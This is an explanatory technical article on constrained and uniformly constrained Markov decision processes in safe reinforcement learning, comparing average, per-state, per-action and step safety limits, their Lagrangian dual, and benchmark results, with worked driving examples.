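# Uniformly constrained Markov decision processes: safety limits on every reachable state, and their Lagrangian dual

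## Background: constrained decision problems and the single multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a step-by-step task in which a decision-maker collects as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and researchers have since applied it to electricity grids, communication networks, robots and finance. According to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, it is also the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error under explicit limits on harm. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) introduced the uniformly constrained version (UCMDP) in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*.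 A UCMDP applies the limit to every state and action the policy can reach, whereas an ordinary CMDP limits the cost only on average.

### A car behind a lorry

In a simple example with made-up numbers, a car is stuck behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road. The car has two possible *states*, "behind" and "open road". Behind the lorry, it has two possible *actions*, wait and overtake. Waiting keeps it there, and overtaking puts it on the open road for good. Every step at full speed, including the overtaking step, earns a *reward* of 1, while waiting earns nothing. One overtaking attempt in five forces an oncoming driver to brake. Each such incident has a *cost* of 1, so an attempt has an expected cost of 0.2. Nothing else has a cost. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

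A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is determined by one number, the probability p of overtaking at each step behind the lorry. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so p is 0 or 1.

Later rewards and costs usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

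Two quantities describe the cost still to come. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at successive steps, then

V_C(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting in state s and following π;

Q_C(s, a) = the same expectation, but with a as the first action and π thereafter.

V_C(s) is therefore the average of Q_C(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. V_R and Q_R are the same expectations for reward. In the example, Q_C(behind, overtake) is 0.2 for every policy because the open road has zero cost. Q_C(behind, wait) is 0.9 × V_C(behind), which depends on p.

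Write J_R for V_R averaged over the starting states, and J_C for V_C averaged in the same way. The CMDP is then

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ε.

The constraint is an *average limit*. (Many papers instead require some useful quantity to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.) Suppose every trip starts behind the lorry and ε = 0.1.

| Chance of overtaking at each step | Expected total reward | Expected total cost |
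|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/11 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 9.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 |

### Counting visits turns the problem into a linear programme

Total reward is a nonlinear function of the policy. Overtaking with probability one half yields 9.1 rather than 5, because a car that waits now gets another chance at the next step. These compounding probabilities make larger problems non-convex, so a local search is no longer guaranteed to find the global optimum. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) constructed a small CMDP in which the reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the set of parameters that meet the limit is not convex.

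The awkwardness goes away with a change of variable. The *occupancy measure* d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s:

d(s, a) = Σ γ^t × Pr(state s and action a at step t), summed over t.

Some authors multiply d by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to one. Total reward is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, and total cost is the sum of d(s, a) × c(s, a), so both are linear in d.

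Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries have to be non-negative, and they have to balance: the discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of moves into it from any state, itself included. Any table that passes both tests belongs to some policy, and dividing recovers it:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / (the sum of d(s, a′) over all actions a′).

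The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) goes through the proof, which also covers policies that remember the past. Each such policy has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy, so there is no advantage to using memory. The division fails at states that are never visited, but the policy there can be anything because it affects neither total.

A finite CMDP is a linear programme because its objective, limit and balance equations are all linear, and standard software solves such programmes efficiently at moderate sizes. For the car, let x be d(behind, overtake), the discounted number of overtakes, which lies between 0 and 1. Total reward is 10x and total cost is 0.2x. We maximise 10x subject to 0.2x ≤ 0.1, which gives x = 0.5 and a best reward of 5. The balance equation then gives d(behind, wait) = 5, so the probability of overtaking when behind is p =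 0.5/(0.5 + 5) = 1/11.

So the best policy randomises, because one deterministic policy earns nothing and the other breaks the limit. The same can happen in other constrained problems. Without a limit, the linear programme always has an optimum at a corner of the feasible region, and the corners are deterministic policies. Adding a limit cuts off part of the region, and the new optimum can lie on the cut, between two of the old corners. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M limits, some optimal memoryless policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single limit, such a policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

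Ruling out randomized policies makes the problem harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, by reduction from the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The post also gives a two-state CMDP whose best policy depends on the distribution of starting states, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every starting state.

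### The multiplier as a price

A linear programme needs the transition probabilities, and it needs a table entry for every state and action. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noted that it was unclear how to extend the method to unknown models or to large and continuous state spaces. Learning algorithms therefore mostly take another route, through a *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0, the price the optimiser puts on one unit of constraint violation. The Lagrangian is

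L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − ε).

For a fixed policy, the worst case is found by minimising L over λ ≥ 0. If the policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 minimises L, which then equals J_R. If the policy breaks the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. Maximising this worst-case value over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the original CMDP.

The *dual* problem swaps the order of maximisation and minimisation. It first maximises over policies for a fixed multiplier λ, which gives g(λ) = max_π L(π, λ), and then minimises g over λ. The swap is useful because, for fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the expected discounted sum of r − λc plus the constant λε, so finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a penalised reward.

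For the car, L = 10x − λ(0.2x − 0.1). The best policy is to overtake at once when λ is below 50 and to wait for ever when it is above 50. So g(λ) is 10 − 0.1λ for λ up to 50 and 0.1λ for larger λ. Its minimum is at λ = 50, where g = 5, the same value as in the linear programme. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened, so loosening the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the best reward by 0.01 × 50, from 5 to 5.5.

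### Why the duality gap is zero

The value g(λ) is never below the constrained optimum, because any policy that meets the limit has L at least as large as its reward. The difference between the smallest g and the constrained optimum is the *duality gap*. Non-convex problems often have a positive gap, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that CMDPs have none if rewards are bounded and *Slater's condition* holds, which requires some policy to meet the limit with some margin.

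Their proof goes back to the occupancy measure. Let P(ε) be the best reward attainable under limit ε. Take the best policies for two different limits and average their occupancy measures. The average is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, and because everything is linear, that policy's reward and cost are the averages too. So P at the average of two limits is at least the average of P at each, which makes P a concave curve. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at ε and lies above it everywhere else, and Slater's condition stops the line from being vertical. Call its slope λ. For any policy π,

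J_R(π) ≤ P(J_C(π)) ≤ P(ε) + λ (J_C(π) − ε).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ) ≤ P(ε). This holds for every policy π, so g(λ) ≤ P(ε). Since g(λ) is also never less than P(ε), the two are equal.

In a finite CMDP, linear-programming theory shows that the duality gap is zero whenever some policy meets the limit, even with no margin. Slater's condition, which requires a policy that meets the limit with some margin, matters for continuous states and for bounding the multiplier. Ding and colleagues showed that if a policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference between the constrained optimal reward and that policy's reward, divided by ξ. In the car example, waiting forever yields 5 less reward than the constrained optimum and leaves a margin of 0.1, so the bound is 50, which equals the optimal multiplier.

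The result nearly holds when a neural network represents the policy. Paternain and colleagues showed that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating arbitrary policies. They conceded that most policy networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, and so cannot approximate every policy.

### Learning the policy and the price together

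The usual algorithm alternates two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the penalised reward r − λc.
2. Set λ to λ + η (J_C(π) − ε), or to zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size.

The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it with room to spare. In a test by Paternain and colleagues, a simulated agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and the limit required it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved step 1 exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the exact solution with a single gradient step, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

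Realistic tasks have too many states for a table, so *actor-critic learning* carries out step 1 instead. The actor is a neural network that outputs the policy. The critics are networks that estimate Q_R and Q_C, and the one for Q_C is called the *safety critic*. As the actor runs in the environment, the program records each state, action, reward, cost and next state. Training then moves the safety critic's estimate of Q_C(s, a) towards the observed cost plus γ times its own estimate for the next state and action. It updates the reward critic the same way, with reward in place of cost. The program then adjusts the actor's parameters to make an action more likely in proportion to Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a). An action with high reward but high future cost therefore becomes more likely when λ is small and less likely when λ is large. Training to convergence before every change to λ would take too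 long, so in practice the program updates the actor, the critics and λ in parallel.

Even with zero duality gap, the procedure may not settle on the right policy. If λ starts at 0 and step 1 is solved exactly each time, the car overtakes, the cost of 0.2 exceeds the limit, and λ rises past 50. The policy then switches to waiting, the cost drops to zero, and λ falls again. The policy keeps switching between these two extremes without ever reaching 1/11, and only its average over many rounds has the right reward and cost. Knowing the optimal multiplier would not help, because at exactly 50 every policy has the same Lagrangian. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, the optimal policies are among those that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other maximisers may break the limit or earn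 too little. Such ties occur whenever the optimum has to randomise, because a penalised problem always has a deterministic solution as well.

For their version of the alternating update, Ding and colleagues proved that after T rounds the average shortfall in reward and the average constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, however many states and actions there are. This guarantee covers the average over all rounds, not the last policy. To apply it, an engineer would have to store every intermediate policy and draw one at random, and Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a single draw may violate the constraints badly. Practitioners instead deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee.

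Researchers disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should change faster. In the convergence proofs that Paternain and colleagues built on, the policy adapts quickly to a slowly changing multiplier. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues for the reverse, based on a simulation with one state and two actions in which only the slow variable converged. When the multiplier was slow, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. The paper's author had not seen a complete analysis of the reversed scheme. The two views can be reconciled, since a slow multiplier is enough for someone who wants the right multiplier and the right average, while anyone who needs a single usable policy has reason to slow the policy down.

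Other remedies damp the swings directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced oscillation and overshoot with a technique from industrial control, in which the multiplier responds to the violation's current size and trend as well as its accumulated total. Lu and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the violation. They proved that if the program solves each round's policy problem accurately enough, the last policy itself is close to optimal and close to satisfying the limit.

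## Why an average limit can leave rare states dangerous

A policy can meet an average limit and still be dangerous in particular states. Zhou and colleagues introduced the UCMDP to address this problem. They argued that limiting only the expected cost can lead to high-risk behaviour in states the policy seldom visits, because low costs in common states can offset high costs in rare ones. They had self-driving cars in mind, and wanted human safety to come before progress along the route even in rare events.

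J_C averages V_C over the starting states, so a state that begins a share μ of all trips can have an expected cost of up to ε/μ if every other starting state has zero cost. This bound rises as the state becomes rarer, and for a state that begins one trip in a thousand, it is a thousand times the limit ε. The average limit does restrict how common dangerous states can be. Because costs are never negative, at most one trip in k can begin in a state whose expected cost is k times the limit or more.

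States that come up later in a trip count for even less, because of discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, as for the car behind the lorry, and one trip in a hundred leads, after ten steps, to a state from which every later step brings an incident. V_C is 10 in that state, a hundred times the limit, but the state adds only 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.035 to J_C, roughly a third of the limit.

### A driver on dry and icy roads

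In a simpler example, also with made-up numbers, a driver meets a dry road on 90% of trips and ice on the other 10%. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and driving slowly earns 0. Driving slowly has no crash risk, while driving fast has a crash risk of 0.005 on a dry road and 0.05 on ice. The limit ε is 0.01. Each trip involves one decision, so V_C is the crash risk on that trip.

If the driver always goes fast, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095. This policy meets the average limit and earns the highest possible reward, 1, so it is the best policy for the CMDP. Yet the risk on ice is five times the limit, and more than half of all crashes happen there.

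A *state limit* applies to V_C from each state separately. It changes nothing on dry roads, where the risk is already below the limit of 0.01. On ice, a driver who goes fast with probability q has a crash risk of 0.05q, so q can be at most 0.2. The reward falls to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the average crash risk falls to 0.0055.

The average limit also depends on how often the road is icy. If ice covers more than one trip in nine, always driving fast breaks the average limit too, even though the driver behaves exactly as before. Under the state limit the risk is at most 0.01 whatever the weather. This matters when a policy learns in a simulator and the mix of situations on real roads turns out to be different. (In language-model training, the average runs over prompts, and the same problem arises.)

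The single multiplier cannot correct the behaviour on ice, because its update depends only on J_C − ε. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that two policies with the same mean cost produce the same update, however differently they spread that cost. For the driver who always goes fast, J_C − ε is −0.0005, so the multiplier falls to zero and the algorithm then maximises reward with no penalty.

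### Bad states and bad luck

An average limit also averages over random outcomes, and so does a state limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The mean is 10, which is within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. If the ten bad episodes all start in one recognisable state, V_C is 100 in that state and a state limit of 25 rules the policy out. But if all hundred episodes start in the same state and the bad ones occur by chance, V_C is 10 there and the policy passes.

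Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, drew the same distinction for methods that limit a percentile of the cost instead of its mean. A percentile limit accounts for unlucky episodes, but these methods still pool episodes from all starting states, so a particular state can remain unsafe.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Ma and colleagues began with a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. With a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop. They trained a policy under an average limit, using only starts that left enough room to stop, then tested it from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The starts from which the car avoided a collision did not match those from which braking can prevent one.

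They then compared their method with three that use an average limit. Their method enforces a state limit with a *multiplier network*, a neural network that returns a separate multiplier for each state. Of the other three, constrained policy optimization (CPO) chooses each policy update to satisfy an approximation of the average limit, while TRPO-L and PPO-L each combine a standard learning algorithm with a single multiplier.

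The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot collects bonuses while avoiding obstacles. Each unsafe action had a cost of 1, and the aim was to keep unsafe actions to at most 10% of steps. With γ = 0.99, this corresponds to a limit on V_C of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
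|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-L | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-L | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-L | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal | PPO-L | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

Feasible Actor-Critic's safety came with lower returns, which were 9% to 33% below the other methods' in Point-Button and 32% to 60% below in Car-Goal.

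Ma and colleagues also plotted a histogram of V_C over a batch of states during training in Point-Button. Under TRPO-L, the histogram was roughly symmetric and peaked near the limit, so about half the states exceeded it. Under CPO, even more did. Under Feasible Actor-Critic, most states were within the limit, and the researchers attributed the exceptions to *infeasible states*, from which no policy can meet the limit.

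PPO-L in Car-Goal is the best evidence in these results for the averaging argument. Its average was just under 10%, as required, but 47 of its 100 test episodes were still dangerous. The other five baseline results averaged above 10%, so some of their dangerous episodes reflect a failure to meet even the average limit.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the state limit itself. Feasible Actor-Critic had about 6% unsafe steps, well below the 10% allowed, and a lower average reduces the number of dangerous episodes under any kind of limit. A state limit alone would not bring that number down to 3, because a policy with V_C at exactly 10 in every state could still exceed 10 in about half its episodes by chance. A fairer test would have included baselines trained to a limit of about 6%, but the paper has none.

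The learning algorithms also differed. Feasible Actor-Critic builds on soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, whereas the three baselines learn only from fresh experience. In three easier tasks, where simulated robots had to walk below a speed limit, Feasible Actor-Critic earned higher returns than all the baselines. The state limit is unlikely to be the reason, because Ma and colleagues proved that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state limit also meets the average limit. The best possible reward under the average limit is therefore at least as high as under the state limit. The learning algorithm or its tuning probably explains the higher returns, and could explain some of the extra safety in the other tasks.

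In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed this difference by running a single-multiplier method and the state-limited Feasible Actor-Critic on the same learner. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the cost per episode was 9.23 with the single multiplier and 3.29 with Feasible Actor-Critic, but the share of successful trips fell from 74% to 68%. In a simpler task with a speed limit, the costs were about equal (7.28 with the single multiplier and 7.83 with Feasible Actor-Critic). So the learner does not explain all of the benefit, but the benefit appeared in only one of the two tasks.

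The MetaDrive result has its own weakness, because both methods probably exceeded their limit of 0.1 on discounted cost. Even 3.29 incidents, spread over the longest possible episode of 1,000 steps, give a discounted cost of about 0.3 from a typical state. The experiment therefore compares how far the two methods exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues also gave no count of dangerous episodes, so their results cannot confirm the most striking numbers from Safety Gym.

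A later experiment kept the optimiser fixed but targeted unlucky episodes rather than dangerous states. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) modified CPO to ignore reward and only reduce cost whenever recent episode costs drift too far from a safe reference distribution. Across four Safety Gymnasium tasks, 26% to 78% of episodes under ordinary CPO met the cost limit late in training, compared with about 99% under the modified version. Among the episodes that met the limit, returns fell by almost half in the two tasks where the robot had to reach goals, but by only 2% and 8% in the two where it had to circle. Here too, ordinary CPO often exceeded even the average limit, so averaging does not fully explain why fewer of its episodes met the limit.

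### The case for an average limit

The average limit has practical advantages. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute its popularity to expected cost having the same structure as expected reward, which makes the penalised reward possible. They list more than twenty algorithms for the average limit and fewer than ten for any other kind. The average limit also has some of the best software support. They note that limits that must hold with certainty usually reduce reward, and they recommend choosing a limit based on how much safety a task needs.

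For some costs, such as energy, the average is what matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends CMDP methods for budgets on cumulative or expected cost, and other tools for rare events or for states a system must never enter. A delivery robot that uses extra power on a hilly route can make up for it on a flat one, leaving the electricity bill unchanged. A separate limit on each route would slow the robot on hills for no benefit.

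If only the total number of crashes matters, and not whether they happen on ice, an average limit set at the desired total gives the highest reward. The case for a limit on every state is strongest when it matters who bears the risk, or when rare situations may become more common after training.

Tightening the average limit sometimes produces the same policy as a state limit. In the driving example, this happens at an average limit of 0.0055. Slowing down on ice removes ten times as much risk per unit of lost reward as slowing down on a dry road, so the best policy slows down on ice first.

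This depends on the rewards, though. Suppose the icy trips are ambulance calls, and driving fast on them earns 20 instead of 1. Speed then earns 400 per unit of risk on ice and 200 on a dry road. Under an average limit of 0.0055, the best policy drives fast on every icy trip, still at five times the acceptable risk, and slows down on eight out of nine dry ones. Lowering the average limit to 0.001 would bring the risk on ice down to 0.01, but the driver would never go fast on a dry road and the reward would be 0.4. A limit of 0.01 on each state allows a reward of 1.3. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in practice, where policies trained with one multiplier for all states tend to be too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

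*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a tight enough limit on average cumulative cost also limits the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. Every episode that enters an unsafe state contains at least one unsafe step. Without discounting, if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of episodes can contain any. With discounting, the limit has to be slightly tighter.

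A tight average limit may also rule out acceptable policies, because a policy can exceed the limit even when nearly all its episodes are safe. If one episode in 200 contains ten unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the average is 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, five times the limit, although 99.5% of episodes are safe. The guarantee also pools all starting states, so if a rare state begins 1% of episodes, every one of those episodes could be unsafe without breaking the limit.

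## What exactly is limited, and in which states

A state limit of 0.01 still lets the driver go fast on one icy trip in five, although each of those fast trips has a crash risk of 5%. The slow trips bring the average down. Zhou and colleagues closed this gap by applying the limit to each action separately. Their UCMDP is

maximise J_R(π) subject to Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε for every s and a with d(s, a) > 0.

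This constraint is the *pair limit*. The condition d(s, a) > 0 restricts it to *reachable* pairs, those where the policy has some chance of visiting the state and taking that action there. A policy can meet the limit by behaving more carefully after a risky action, or by never taking the action. The limit applies to each kind of cost if there are several, such as collisions and leaving the lane.

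Other definitions do not sum future costs. A *step limit* caps the immediate cost of every step at a threshold w. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) instead bound the largest value that a function h(s) takes along a trajectory. The function is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For a car that must stay 10 metres behind the vehicle in front, h could be 10 minus the distance in metres.

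| Limit | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit | J_C(π) ≤ ε | The average over starting states |
| State limit | V_C(s) ≤ ε | Each state separately |
| Pair limit | Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε | Each reachable state-action pair |
| Step limit | c(s, a, s′) ≤ w | Each transition that can occur |
| Reachability limit | V_h(s) = max h(s_t) over all t ≤ 0 | Each starting state from which some policy can achieve it |

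The limits lead to four different policies for the driver on dry and icy roads. The last row shows a step limit or reachability limit under which any crash is a violation.

| Limit | Fast on dry roads | Fast on ice | Reward | Average crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit of 0.01 | Always | Always | 1.00 | 0.0095 |
| State limit of 0.01 | Always | One trip in five | 0.92 | 0.0055 |
| Pair limit of 0.01 | Always | Never | 0.90 | 0.0045 |
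| No possible crash | Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

Driving fast on ice has a Q_C of 0.05, so the pair limit forbids it. This reduces the reward by only 0.02 compared with the state limit, but the loss can be much larger. For the car behind the lorry, overtaking has a Q_C of 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the pair limit never lets the car overtake and the reward is 0, whereas the state limit allows a reward of 5. If ε rises to 0.2, the pair limit lets the car overtake at once and the reward jumps to 10, which is one sign that the problem is no longer convex.

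The pair limit is also awkward for continuous actions such as steering angles, which both of Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks have. Policy networks often output a normal distribution over such actions, which gives every angle some probability density. Read literally, the limit then applies to every angle in every reachable state, so one dangerous angle violates it.

### Which limit implies which

V_C(s) is the average of Q_C(s, a) over the policy's actions, so a policy that meets the pair limit also meets the state limit in every reachable state. Starting states are reachable, so the policy also meets the average limit. The reverse implications fail, as the driver example shows. But for a deterministic policy, which takes only one action in each state, the pair limit and the state limit are the same on reachable states.

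Step limits fit into this order if costs are never negative. Q_C(s, a) is the expected immediate cost plus the discounted cost of everything after it, so a pair limit of ε also caps the expected immediate cost at ε. Conversely, if the expected immediate cost of every reachable pair is at most (1 − γ)ε, the discounted sum is at most ε, so the pair limit holds. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a step limit of 0.01 guarantees the pair limit, which in turn guarantees a step limit of 0.1.

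Researchers define step limits differently. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) applies the limit to every transition on every possible trajectory from every possible starting state. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) limit only the expected cost at each step, which allows occasional violations. They then replace this with a limit on the expected maximum cost over an episode, because a separate constraint for every step would take too much computation. Their algorithm tracks the highest cost so far and, whenever a step exceeds it, records the excess. The excesses add up to the maximum, so methods built for sums of costs can handle it.

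They present the two versions as the same problem, but limiting the expected maximum cost is stricter than limiting each step's expected cost. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation with a cost of 1. Each step's expected cost is 0.001, but the expected maximum is 0.63 because 63% of episodes contain at least one violation. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for a still stricter limit, keeping the maximum within bounds with high probability, not just in expectation.

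These differences disappear when the limit is zero, so the choice between types of limit matters for tasks that have to tolerate some risk. Suppose each unsafe state has a cost of 1 and each safe state has a cost of 0. The expected total is then zero only if the policy has no chance of ever entering an unsafe state. The average, state, pair, step and reachability limits all require exactly this, provided some policy can achieve it from every starting state.

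### The narrow corridor

Zhou and colleagues preferred the pair limit to the step limit and gave the example of two vehicles meeting at a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than giving way because nobody knows what the other driver will do. They argued that a step limit would keep the car out and make exploration too conservative, whereas a UCMDP would let it enter and learn to negotiate the corridor safely.

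The step limit Zhou and colleagues had in mind comes from *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Zhao, He and colleagues survey what they call state-wise constrained Markov decision processes (SCMDPs). Zhou and colleagues describe the SCMDP's cost as depending only on the state, but in the survey it can also depend on the action and the next state. The survey's example about driving is avoiding collisions rather than staying out of risky places. Whether the car may enter a risky place depends on whether the cost is for being there or only for colliding.

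| What has a cost | Step limit of 0.01 | Pair limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the corridor with another vehicle: 1 | Forbids entry | Forbids entry |
| A collision: 1 | Allows entry only if no collision is possible | Allows entry if the discounted collision risk is at most 0.01 |
| Each step: its estimated collision risk | Allows entry if each step's risk is at most 0.01 | Allows entry if the discounted total is at most 0.01 |

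If the corridor itself has the cost, the step limit and a pair limit of 0.01 both forbid entry. For the car to pass, the pair limit would have to allow several costly steps, as the limit of 10 in Safety Gym does.

If only collisions have a cost, Zhou and colleagues are right that a strict step limit rules out even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, whereas the pair limit allows it. But the step limit still lets the car enter if it has a way through that cannot end in a collision, such as creeping forward and backing out when the other vehicle moves.

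If the cost is the risk itself, the pair limit can be stricter than the step limit. Suppose the corridor takes five steps, each with a collision risk of 0.003. The step limit allows entry because each step's risk is well below 0.01. With γ = 0.9, however, the discounted total is about 0.012, so the pair limit forbids entry.

The UCMDP's formal definition causes a further problem because it gives each state a cost of 0 or 1, and Q_C includes the present state's cost. In a state with a cost of 1, Q_C is therefore at least 1 whatever the car does next. If ε is below 1, the constraint rules out every policy with any chance of reaching such a state, so the UCMDP is as strict as the strictest step limit. The corridor argument then fails, because any chance of a collision would keep the car out of the corridor under both constraints.

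In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by attaching the cost to the transition instead. The Q_C of the action before a crash then includes the cost of the crash multiplied by its probability, and the state after the crash need not have any cost. Ending the episode at the crash also works, since no further action follows. The driving examples here use costs on transitions.

A step limit on the finished policy does not restrict the car's exploration during training. The survey by Zhao and colleagues distinguishes methods that are safe only after training from methods that stay safe throughout, and only the second kind would have to keep the car out of the corridor while it learns.

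### Starting states and later states

Ma and colleagues define their state limit only for starting states, so discounting can still make later dangers count for little. With γ = 0.9, a certain crash 22 steps ahead adds only 0.9²² ≈ 0.098 to V_C, so a policy that always crashes at that point meets a limit of 0.1 from the start. One step before the crash, however, V_C is 1, so a limit on every reachable state rules this policy out. Ma and colleagues' algorithm comes closer to such a limit than their definition does, because it draws training states from all stored experience, not only from the beginnings of episodes.

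*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows how an average limit can lead to a bad decision halfway through a task. A rover has to pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher reward, but with probability one half it contains rocks, which damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is 80% accurate.

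Before the sensor reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which is just within the limit. Under the best policy for the average limit, the rover enters tunnel A whatever the reading. Half the time, the sensor indicates rocks and the expected cost rises to 8, but the rover still goes in. The average stays within the limit because the expected cost is only 2 after a clear reading. Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction".

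The limit applies again at every *belief* the rover can reach, meaning the probabilities it currently assigns to where the rocks are. Under this rule, the rover takes tunnel A only after a clear reading. A limit on the worst case would keep it out of tunnel A even after a clear reading, because there is still a 20% chance of rocks.

Their limit differs from the pair limit only in counting cost already incurred. If η is the remaining budget and c the expected cost of the current step, the next budget is (η − c)/γ. Wachi and colleagues use the same rule, with actual costs, to turn a limit on total cost into a step limit whose threshold is the remaining budget. A UCMDP gives every state the full ε, whatever has happened before. Without discounting, a rover that has used 4 units of a wheel-damage budget of 5 could still plan for another 5 under a UCMDP, but only for 1 under Ho and colleagues'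 rule. A remaining budget makes more sense than a fixed limit for wear or energy, but less for pedestrian safety, since a pedestrian met late in a trip should be no less safe than one met early.

An average limit can also be too strict in later states. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example from Haviv (1996). With probability 1/2, a system enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a choice between earning $10 per step and earning $20 per step but spending 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the average time in bad states is 12.5%. A system that started at the choice could take the $20, but from the original start this would give an average of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. The policy therefore has to take the $10 to make up for the time spent in bad states in the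 other region.

Applying the limit to every reachable state would leave the problem with no solution, because no policy can bring the bad region below 20%. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to things the decision-maker can control.

### States from which no policy is safe

The same difficulty arises in driving. A car at speed v with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead at that speed, no policy can avoid a crash. The car still meets a step limit on collisions because it has not hit anything yet, but it is already in an infeasible state.

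Yu and colleagues distinguish three sets of states:

- The *safe set* contains the states with no violation at present, so h(s) ≤ 0.
- The *feasible set of a policy* contains the states from which that policy never causes a violation.
- The *largest feasible set* contains the states from which at least one policy never causes a violation.

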